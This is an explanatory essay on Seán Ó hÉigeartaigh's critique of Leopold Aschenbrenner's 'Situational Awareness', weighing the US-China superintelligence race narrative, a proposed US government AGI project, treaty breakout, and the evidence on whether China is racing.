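# Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's critique of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

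## What Aschenbrenner argued about China and a US government project

In "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead", a series of essays published on 4 June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States must reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive work) before China does, and that the US government will end up running the effort. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI governance at Cambridge, objected that writing of this kind helps to bring about the race it describes. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the US might set up and secure such an effort, says the idea of a government project entered the mainstream with Aschenbrenner's essays. It also notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial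 general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people.

### The two men

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on its Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says the leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers for comments, and that a major reason for his firing was a memo warning the board that the company's security was too weak to keep out Chinese spies. OpenAI denies that the memo played any part. Security against Chinese spying became central to what he later wrote about China.

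Lawfare noted in its discussion of the essays that Aschenbrenner was already raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on their thesis. The fund, also called Situational Awareness, had reached $1.5 billion when Goldman (2025) profiled him for Fortune. It peaked at $45 billion, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*. In July 2026 AI shares fell, lenders called for more collateral, and Aschenbrenner sold most of the fund's public holdings to the trading firm Citadel. About $10 billion remained, including a stake in the AI company Anthropic. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, gives a lower figure of more than $20 billion for the fund before the crash and says he was discussing a return to trading with borrowed money as of November 2026. He therefore stands to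 gain if the build-out he forecast continues. But greed is a poor explanation for the essays, because he reportedly gave up equity worth close to a million dollars when he left OpenAI rather than sign the exit documents.

Ó hÉigeartaigh took a doctorate in genome evolution at Trinity College Dublin before he turned to global risks. He was the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity now lists him as an associate director and programme director at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He directs the AI: Futures and Responsibility programme, which belongs to both centres. He works on the governance of the most advanced AI and its effect on relations between states. He came to the subject of China through working with Chinese colleagues, whereas Aschenbrenner came to it through a worry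 about espionage. Ó hÉigeartaigh's biography at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy lists projects on AI governance with research leaders in China, as well as his role as co-chair of the governance programme at the World AI Conference.

### From AGI to a contest with China

*Situational Awareness* is 165 pages long, and Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, warned that it rests on a good deal of speculation and projection. Aschenbrenner makes his case about China mostly in two chapters, *The Free World Must Prevail* and *The Project*. Each claim in that case depends on the one before.

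Aschenbrenner's argument starts from the forecast that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". His geopolitical claims depend on only one further technical step, the automation of AI research. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, he argued, a developer can run a hundred million copies of it and get a decade's progress in a year. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts superintelligence about a year after AGI. Aschenbrenner's own dates are a little looser, with this "intelligence explosion" under way by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030.

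Aschenbrenner argued that whoever built superintelligence first would hold what the literature calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition was perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology of an Iraqi army about its own size. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead and 31 tanks lost, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks lost. He reasoned that superintelligence would compress a century of military invention into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. He thought such a lead would probably defeat even a nuclear deterrent, by finding submarines, sabotaging launchers with tiny drones and producing interceptors by the thousand. If the intelligence explosion were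 fast enough, a lead of "mere months" might be enough.

The Gulf War only partly supports this step, which is the boldest in the argument. The coalition's advantage came from weapons that were already built and that its troops had trained with, whereas a lead in superintelligence begins as a lead in research. Aschenbrenner granted that nobody knows how much friction would slow things down, but he argued that robot factories would close the gap between inventing and building, and that hacking alone might be enough to shut down an older military. The blogger Sam Harsimony replied that a few years would not be enough to build the hardware, and that disabling nuclear weapons in time was unrealistic. Others who disputed much else in the essays accepted this step because they thought a true superintelligence would not need long.

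Aschenbrenner rated China's models as at best level with those of second-tier American labs, and he did not write that China was racing in 2024. He warned that "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", it would have a clear way to compete, which was to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms".

Aschenbrenner's claim about China's capacity to build rests on chips and electricity. China could already make chips at 7 nanometres, the generation of Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B was only two to three times worse in performance per dollar than an equivalent Nvidia chip. He argued that this gap matters less than it seems because fabricating the processor costs under 5 percent of what Nvidia charges for it, and processors make up only 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data centre. He left open how many such chips China could make. He saw power as the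 tighter limit, since he expected the largest training cluster to need 100 gigawatts, but China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

The prospect of theft explains why Aschenbrenner cared so much about security. He expected Western labs to stay well ahead in algorithms by default, with a lead that might soon be equivalent to having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. But he thought the labs were so easy to penetrate that China could steal their methods or the finished model. He rejected the view that stolen methods are useless without the know-how of the people who developed them, arguing that Chinese engineers had already shown they could train large models and that the rest "could be conveyed in a one-hour call".

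Aschenbrenner allowed that Beijing might bungle the effort or smother AI with regulation, but wrote that he would not count on it. He argued for planning on the assumption that the US "will face a full-throated Chinese AGI effort". He expected dramatic advances in AI, trillion-dollar clusters and soaring revenues to spur Beijing to act, just as they would Washington. He did not include American talk of a race among the causes, which is relevant to the dispute with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

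Aschenbrenner argued that a Chinese victory would be so bad because it would be permanent. Past dictatorships fell to coups and revolts, but a ruler with a perfectly obedient robotic army and police would not have to fear either. He said he did not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, and that he favoured democracy because he did not know what the right values were and wanted a system that could correct its mistakes.

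### The lead as a margin of safety

Aschenbrenner also valued a lead for safety reasons, because he thought the intelligence explosion extremely dangerous in itself. Developers might need to stop for six months in the middle of it to check that they could still control their systems, or to devote a large share of their computing power to safety research. A country two years ahead could "cash in" parts of its lead to do this. With a lead of two months, he wrote, "we have no margin at all for safety", and both sides would rush through the most dangerous period for fear of the other. In a podcast interview that same month, as recorded in Mowshowitz's notes, *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he likewise said that the riskiest situation would be a struggle between rivals only months apart.

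Aschenbrenner argued that the first priority was to stop the theft of American AI research, because the US could not keep a lead that a rival could quickly copy. He thought private companies could not prevent theft by a determined state, so the government would have to be involved. He expected a government-led American AGI effort, which he called The Project, in some form by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner modelled the arrival of a government project on two precedents. In early 2020 American officials played down Covid for weeks, then within a few more weeks shut down the country and appropriated trillions of dollars. The atomic bomb project took longer to get going. Einstein's letter reached the president in 1939, Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for his research, and a full-scale programme began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expected AI to follow the same pattern, with frightening demonstrations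 and perhaps the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs, until officials asked whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. He expected this shift around 2026 or 2027, so the forecast can only now be checked.

Aschenbrenner argued that the Project need not mean literal nationalisation. He imagined something closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of cloud companies, AI labs and the government, with the labs merging more or less voluntarily and a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site. Congress would fund it, and he suggested that the Senate confirm the key officials. One reason for the Project was security, but he also did not want a chief executive or a nonprofit board to have sole control of what would at first be the most powerful weapon in existence. He doubted that competing labs would slow down when they should,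 or that ordinary regulation could keep pace with a crisis that changed every week.

### Why he doubted a treaty

An obvious alternative is for the US and China to agree to develop AGI slowly. Aschenbrenner gave this a paragraph and a long footnote. "This seems fanciful to me," he wrote. His first reason was that by the time both governments believed in AGI strongly enough to fear it and negotiate, they would also believe that military and economic supremacy depended on it, so each would want to win.

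His second reason is breakout, the arms controllers' term for a party abandoning an agreement and racing to build the weapon. In the footnote, he argues that the treaties of the 1980s held because they left the US and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a side that cheated by building some more gained almost nothing. In a world with no nuclear weapons, however, the first state to build a few in secret would have a decisive advantage over all the others. He considers the naval limits of the 1920s similarly vulnerable to breakout because technology was moving fast at the time. An agreement on superintelligence would be vulnerable too. If a lead of a few months is decisive, the side that gets it through a secret crash programme wins everything, and each side knows the other is aware of this.

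The reasoning is sound, but it depends on the earlier claim that a lead of months would matter a great deal. If a three-month lead were worth little, a treaty on AI would look more like those of the 1980s. The argument also works only if the crash programme stays hidden long enough to succeed, which the footnote assumes. Aschenbrenner hedged the claim by limiting it to "the early phase around superintelligence" and calling the odds of a good enough agreement slim.

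Aschenbrenner did leave room for a later deal. Once it is clear that the United States will win decisively, he argued, it should offer China and other adversaries a guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules and limits on military uses. His models were Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mowshowitz's remark in his notes on the interview that the essays place "essentially zero hope in cooperation" is therefore fair for the period before an American lead is secure but too strong for the period after it. The plan is weakest in the transition between the two, because China would have to watch the US pull ahead for good during years when Aschenbrenner himself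 expected "tremendous" incentives for a first strike. He gave averting a last-ditch attack as one reason for making the offer.

### Forecast and advice

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner presented his argument mainly as a prediction: "my main claim is not normative, but descriptive." He predicted that AGI would come soon, that the US and Chinese governments would recognize this and compete, and that the US government would take charge whether or not anyone wanted it to. He also recommended locking down the labs immediately, building the computing clusters in the United States rather than in "dictatorships that offer easy money", having the labs work with the military and the intelligence agencies, bringing in democratic allies, and keeping a lead of about two years.

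"Situational Awareness" mixes prediction with advocacy. Aschenbrenner calls The Project both inevitable and the only sane option in the same chapter, and in the chapter on China he writes that "the United States must win". He also treats the forecast as a reason to act: "If the government project is inevitable, earlier seems better." Anyone in Washington who acts on that reasoning makes the forecast more likely to come true. Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism has force because the essays' readers include officials, investors and engineers whose behaviour the essays predict.

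Later that June, Aschenbrenner corrected a common reading of his argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, discussed a draft of a critical review with him. Mowshowitz had set out a crude version of the argument, in which only the race matters, nobody can prevent it, and America should therefore do everything in its power to win. Aschenbrenner confirmed that this was not his view. Mowshowitz then restated Aschenbrenner's position as the claim that superintelligence is coming, and that how people build and use it will matter more than anything else. In this restatement, a close race between nations or labs almost certainly ends badly, and so does a rival's victory. Only a government-led effort with government-grade security can prevent a close race, and the lead it protects can provide time for safety and a strong negotiating position.

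That position is more careful than the slogan about winning, and "Situational Awareness" makes much the same case where it discusses a two-year lead. The purpose of the lead becomes room for caution rather than victory for its own sake. But this changes little about what Washington would do next or what Beijing would see it doing. Mowshowitz came away thinking that his and Aschenbrenner's views were closer than he had supposed, but he was still far less hopeful than Aschenbrenner about controlling superintelligence and far less ready to write off an agreement with China.

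## What Ó hÉigeartaigh objected to, and the exchanges that followed

Ó hÉigeartaigh disagrees with Aschenbrenner more deeply than Mowshowitz does. He argues that the contest Aschenbrenner wants America to win is mostly an American narrative, and that repeating it could make the contest real. He made this argument in a 2018 conference paper and in work from 2025 and 2026, so these sources do not show how he reacted to the essays in June 2024. Aschenbrenner is not known to have published a reply.

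Ó hÉigeartaigh objects to the race narrative, the claim that the US and China are competing to reach AGI or superintelligence first and that the winner will dominate. In the second half of 2025, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on China's AI strategy, called this "a powerful, yet misleading narrative" in an op-ed for The Wire China. They accept that the two countries are rivals and that, for now, they will inevitably compete in AI as they do elsewhere. But they argue that Beijing wants AI mainly for economic development and has not made AGI a national goal.

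Aschenbrenner was predicting a race with China, which he thought had yet to wake up to AGI. "In the race to AGI, the free world's very survival will be at stake," he wrote, in a passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, chose as capturing the essence of the case for racing. Evidence that China is not racing today therefore counts against the politicians and executives who say it is, but it doesn't refute his forecast. A critic of the forecast has to show either that China would stay out of the race, or that it would join partly because Americans kept announcing one. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the second argument when he warns of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

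### The 2018 paper

The worry predates the essays. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defence and technology circles noticed at once. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, collects examples from the period. Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition and similar technologies would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

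In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the race narrative and an actual race as separate sources of danger. The risks they named included a temptation to cut corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. The distinction matters because the narrative can do damage even without a race. For example, a laboratory that believes a rival is weeks behind has a reason to skip tests, even if no such rival exists.

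In 2018, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cave wrote that the rhetoric of an AI race reflected real changes, with industry research groups competing for a small pool of talent and states such as China announcing ambitions to lead. His later position is harsher but compatible with this, because the 2018 paper was about competition for advantage in AI generally, while his recent work is about a sprint to superintelligence and permanent dominance.

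Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also considered how the research community should respond to race rhetoric. Aschenbrenner belonged to that community and had left OpenAI less than two months before he told Washington that the United States "must win".

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh makes his fullest argument in "The Most Dangerous Fiction: The Rhetoric and Reality of the AI Race". Springer published it in 2026 as the third chapter of Rangeley and Fairfax's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, a collection on AI's effects on the economy, security and society. It was already circulating in 2025, when Amadori, Behrens and colleagues quoted from it in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*.

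Ó hÉigeartaigh objects to the story that China is racing the US to superintelligence and intends to use it to gain lasting geopolitical dominance. He concludes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this line in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and add that some of these people probably believe what they say, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose.

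Ó hÉigeartaigh breaks the strong version of the race scenario into three assumptions. One is that AI can speed up AI research. Another is that beyond a certain point the leader can keep or even widen its lead indefinitely, giving it a "durable advantage" over its adversaries. The remaining one, judging by how he refers back to it, is that the lead extends from AI research into other domains. Aschenbrenner's argument similarly moves from automated research to military technology to a decisive strategic advantage.

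Ó hÉigeartaigh does not dismiss this chain, and calls it "plausible" that AI development will at some point go through a phase change, after which the leader could consolidate its position for good and turn it into a lasting global advantage. Amadori and colleagues cite him alongside Aschenbrenner when they explain how a small lead might become impossible to overcome. This is the most important point of agreement between the two men, and it makes the chapter's title easy to misread. The fiction in the title is the Chinese competitor, while Ó hÉigeartaigh takes superintelligence and the power it might confer seriously.

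The agreement also makes his objection more serious. Racing for a decisive lead would mostly waste money if such a lead were impossible, but he thinks it may be possible, so he has to reckon with two nuclear-armed governments that each believe the other is about to obtain it.

In their chapter, Rendall and colleagues also cite Ó hÉigeartaigh to support the view that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence or experience of it. Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations to overcome this disbelief around 2026 or 2027. If officials are that hard to persuade, a vivid account from a former insider may help to persuade them as well as forecast events.

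The Transformer article, which names Aschenbrenner, draws on "When the chips are down", a study Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with the article's author and two others about technology companies' part in the race narrative. The article places "Situational Awareness" among the widely read essays of 2024 that spread the idea of AI as a decisive strategic technology, and says the narrative became "a lucrative investment thesis" for Aschenbrenner. It ends with Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement that "the world should not be lost on the basis of a fiction". He calls the race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because it distorts reality and could become self-fulfilling.

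### A race between American companies

Ó hÉigeartaigh does think a race to AGI is under way. He and Loke wrote in The Wire China that American companies are racing one another, with "the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". They wrote that the companies want several things in return for beating China, including new energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data.

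The lobbying record gives this claim some support. By Transformer's count, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and invoked it in every policy proposal. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. The site carried a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

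Aschenbrenner was himself a critic of the labs, and both he and Ó hÉigeartaigh regard competition between American labs as dangerous. Aschenbrenner wanted to bring the companies into a national effort because he expected China to be close behind. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China is not in the race, the US government could instead make the companies slow down without losing to a rival.

That alternative works only if its premise about China is true and remains true for as long as the slowdown lasts. A snapshot of Chinese policy in 2025 cannot establish that it will. The threat may also be real even if the companies profit from warning about it, and the Transformer article grants that some who spread the warning are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

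### Whether talk can bring the race about

The charge of self-fulfilling prophecy holds only if China has not yet committed to a race and what Americans say and do about a race affects whether it will. Rendall and colleagues conclude that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the race narrative takes hold.

Ó hÉigeartaigh directs this charge at Aschenbrenner's advice to plan for "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort" and at Aschenbrenner's claim to be describing the future rather than arguing for it. Aschenbrenner's list of things that would spur Beijing to act did not include American announcements of a race, and Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks they belong on it.

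Others made the same criticism of the essays directly. Mowshowitz complained in his June 2024 review that someone who reasons as Aschenbrenner does would not ask whether this reasoning was causing the race. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, calling his narrative "performative", meaning that it helps create the dangerous world he claims only to describe.

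Aschenbrenner's list suggests he might answer that Chinese officials can see the data centres, chip orders and models for themselves, so an essay would add little to what they already know. If the American build-out would have happened anyway, race talk is a minor cause at most. But race talk and the build-out are hard to separate, since companies use the race to argue for the build-out, and Aschenbrenner called for enormous clusters on American soil partly to beat China. The more the build-out depends on race talk, the stronger Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection becomes.

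There is little direct evidence of a Chinese reaction. Transformer reports an episode from the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, which coincided with the release of the US AI Action Plan. The plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, a Chinese participant said that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This single, secondhand remark suggests that American rhetoric can weaken the cautious side of a Chinese debate, but it doesn't show that such rhetoric can prompt China to launch a national crash programme.

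### What changes when AI becomes national security

Ó hÉigeartaigh's next objection concerns securitisation within the United States. International relations scholars use the term for presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. Once AI is presented this way, the military and intelligence agencies gain more say over it, and rules that might slow American developers begin to look like help for the enemy. He and Loke wrote that companies already invoke the race to argue that slowing American progress at all is too risky when the alternative is unsafe Chinese AGI.

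This objection applies directly to The Project, which was meant to protect a lead that could allow time for safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that a government that has accepted the race as its reason for acting will be reluctant to use its lead for anything except going faster.

Events since 2024 give that worry some weight. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 had proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies" regardless of whether China would do the same. R1 can hardly have caused a decision made on the day of its release. Sacks used the China argument to justify the decision afterwards, which is how Ó hÉigeartaigh says the argument is usually used.

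The race framing can support different policies. The Biden administration used it to restrict China's access to advanced chips, while Trump's officials have used it to argue for spreading American technology as widely as possible. Rendall and colleagues point to the repeated loosening of chip export controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Several of Trump's advisers also doubt that AGI is near. Aschenbrenner expected alarm about China to lead to one large, disciplined government effort, but in its first years that alarm led instead to quarrels over chip sales.

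Rendall and colleagues also find several gaps in the idea that a lead provides a margin of safety. Aschenbrenner assumed that Washington would make safety an important goal, but they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned with its makers' intentions. He feared permanent dictatorship under Beijing, but an American monopoly could give a dictator in Washington the same tools. He also seemed to assume that China would not attack to prevent an American victory. The role he gave Congress in The Project partly addresses the fear of an American dictator, but a monopoly on superintelligence would severely test that safeguard.

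### Whether cooperation got a fair hearing

Aschenbrenner called an early agreement with China "fanciful". In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke responded to this kind of view, though not to Aschenbrenner by name, arguing that there is "far more scope for cooperation than is often understood". They see a strong appetite in China for working together on AI risks, including with the United States.

Aschenbrenner, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke all accept that belief in a winner-takes-all race makes agreement harder. Aschenbrenner takes this as a reason to expect talks to fail. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke treat the belief as something Americans are spreading and could stop spreading. They say the narrative's winner-takes-all character "hamstrings prospects for global cooperation on AI".

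They also list obstacles from other governments, many of them from the United States. The international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. The US Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. American experts have told them or argued publicly that export controls make collaboration on governance harder. On the other side, they mention American concerns about political censorship in Chinese models and about Chinese companies' influence on standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

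By 2026, the race narrative had made cooperation with China politically risky to advocate, though still possible. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at an event with two Chinese scientists that year, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Within about a week, according to Transformer, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side.

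None of this answers Aschenbrenner's argument about breakout from a treaty on superintelligence. A willingness to discuss risks does not show that either government would keep such a treaty, or that anyone could detect cheating in time. But the op-ed is about looser cooperation, such as shared work on safety and technical standards, where breakout is much less of a problem because a country would not gain a decisive lead by leaving a joint research programme.

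The criticism that Aschenbrenner dismissed cooperation too quickly is therefore strongest for modest forms of cooperation. In his paragraph and footnote, he considers a binding agreement and finds it too fragile, but he does not show that smaller steps would fail too. Rendall and colleagues suggest that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other initiatives fail, and that it would make it more likely that whoever first deploys superintelligence knows how to align it. Joint research would still have a drawback for a government determined to win, because some methods that make a model safer also make it more useful, and the rival would get those methods as well.

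## Is China racing to superintelligence?

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks China is not trying to win a race to superintelligence. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he wrote in "The Most Dangerous Fiction," as quoted by Amadori and colleagues. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China was not trying yet but soon would be.

A government racing to superintelligence would probably name it as a goal, at least in the plans officials use to decide what to fund. It would also concentrate its best chips in a few very large projects, spend about as much as the United States and keep its results secret. Published goals are the weakest of these signs, because a state can hide its aims more easily than its use of chips and money. Companies may also have different goals from the government. For example, a founder may want AGI while the officials who regulate the firm want more productive factories.

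### Stated aims

China's most comprehensive plan for AI is the AI+ Initiative, which aims to spread the use of AI across the country's industries. Transformer points out that the plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative's most urgent aims are to boost the economy and ease China's demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions general AI but commits the country only to "explore development paths" for it. Even that commitment may be weaker in Chinese than in English, because the usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

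The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries gain from technologies like these mainly by using them widely, and being first matters less. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, similarly describes Chinese officials as intent on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer, although he calls this a "war for AI supremacy".

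Xi Jinping's speeches fit the same pattern. In July 2026 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI development should be a symphony of global cooperation rather than one country's solo. *Let AI Steadily Improve the Well-Being of All Humanity* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, says he called for open development, safety, respect for different cultures and better global governance. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that he also urged safeguards to keep AI under human control when he visited the White House that September. But speeches to foreign audiences are weak evidence of intent, and a country that is behind has an interest in asking the leading country to share.

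Evidence less favorable to Ó hÉigeartaigh's critique appeared in November 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. An explainer on the journal's website, *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (Qiushi, 2026), repeats the warning and describes AI as a strategic technology that is reshaping the international balance of power.

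Party writers who discuss an intelligence explosion no longer think of AI only as a new kind of electricity. Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to compete once it grasped what AGI could do, and their discussion looks like the start of that understanding. But the journal's writers presented the explosion as a danger that no country can manage alone, and they did not propose that China try to reach it first.

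### Chips, money and secrecy

The Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which Transformer's article calls a necessary condition for a serious state-led AGI effort. This is the best evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, because a state that was short of chips and determined to build AGI would have strong reason to pool the ones it had.

The small scale of Chinese AI is harder to interpret, because it could reflect either a shortage of chips or a lack of interest in racing. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), which draws on conversations with a dozen experts, describes China as significantly behind the United States in computing power and data-centre construction. This is partly because Washington began restricting the sale of advanced chips to China in October 2022. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026)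 finds that the controls made AI development there costlier and less certain. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it would make no sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on scale. If scarcity explains their restraint, they may scale up once chips and capital are easier to get.

The investment gap between China and the United States is large. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, has raised around $2 billion, including from its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. This rough comparison leaves out Chinese giants such as Alibaba and Tencent, which can fund AI from their own revenue. State finance narrows the gap a little. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bank of China announcement of one trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for the whole AI industry over five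 years, which is less than $30 billion a year. Transformer puts American spending on new data centres in the hundreds of billions.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* calls China's rise in AI "a broad national effort" backed by state industrial policy. That is accurate, and Ó hÉigeartaigh does not deny it. Beijing supports AI as it has supported other industries it considers important, and this support can build a powerful AI sector whether or not anyone in government is aiming at superintelligence.

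The evidence of secrecy in China's AI development is mixed. Rendall and colleagues see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China's leading labs publish their models for anyone to download. But Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that the authorities have told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States over security concerns. Since 2020 China has also required licences for exporting some AI technologies, including the algorithms behind personalised recommendations.

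These actions show that the Chinese government regards AI as a strategic asset and wants to stop some of it from leaving the country. But a government secretly preparing to race to superintelligence would be unlikely to let its best labs keep giving away their models.

### "When the chips are down"

Ó hÉigeartaigh has also studied how the belief that China is racing took hold in Washington. He wrote the unpublished paper "When the chips are down" (28 April 2026) with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu also wrote the Transformer article that draws on it, and Hashim edits Transformer, so the article is not an independent check on the paper.

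The paper traces how the technology industry has used the race narrative to promote policies ranging from export controls to military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu presents the material as mostly public: congressional testimony, industry white papers, advertisements, essays and comments to government. The paper examines these alongside contracts, donations and the careers of the officials involved.

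The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI were among the early users of the argument that the US is racing China, and pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter it. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI received a $249 million deal. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. That is hard to reconcile with the investment figures above, unless Wang was counting only some part of government spending.

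Under Biden, the most influential group was worried about AGI itself. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired a national commission that in 2021 called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. People from overlapping research centres and government offices then helped establish the export controls of October 2022. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, later argued for an "entente" of allied countries that would scale up AI quickly while denying rivals the best chips.

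Different companies and investors gained influence under Trump, including Andreessen Horowitz and people close to the investor Peter Thiel. They used the race with China to argue against regulation. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran ads warning that America must protect its competitive edge. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million to back candidates who support the industry's agenda. Nvidia, which wanted to sell more chips abroad, called export controls "misguided" and said America wins by sharing its technology.

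This record shows that many people who warned about China stood to gain from being believed, but that does not make them wrong. The Biden officials who feared Chinese AGI had much less to gain than the contractors did, and contracts that followed lobbying might have been awarded without it. The record also covers American actors, so it cannot show what Chinese leaders want. Liu's article relies on published Chinese plans and interviews with specialists to assess those leaders' aims, which is reasonable but could miss aims that Beijing keeps secret.

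Liu also discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which funded two of the research centres that the article describes as shaping Biden's policy.

### Chinese companies and the case for a race

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2025 that the real race to AGI was among companies based mostly in the United States. That claim has held up less well than his claim about the Chinese state. In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors at a closed meeting that he was devoted to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript that Thompson describes. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, also says its goal is AGI.

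Some Chinese labs are now pursuing recursive self-improvement, the automation of AI research that Aschenbrenner's timetable depends on. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this area.

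Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier on this. He said they see themselves as fast followers, who let the American labs deal with the hard problems of alignment and security and then build on the results. That strategy doesn't require them to win the race, but it gives them a strong reason to stay close to the American labs.

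Chinese researchers also disagree about what they are building. Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both argue that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots and feedback from their surroundings, rather than from a sudden explosion in software. Jacquesthibs has the impression that the companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning convinced of AGI but not of superintelligence. If he is right, they are pursuing something of great commercial value but don't believe that the first to reach it will rule the world.

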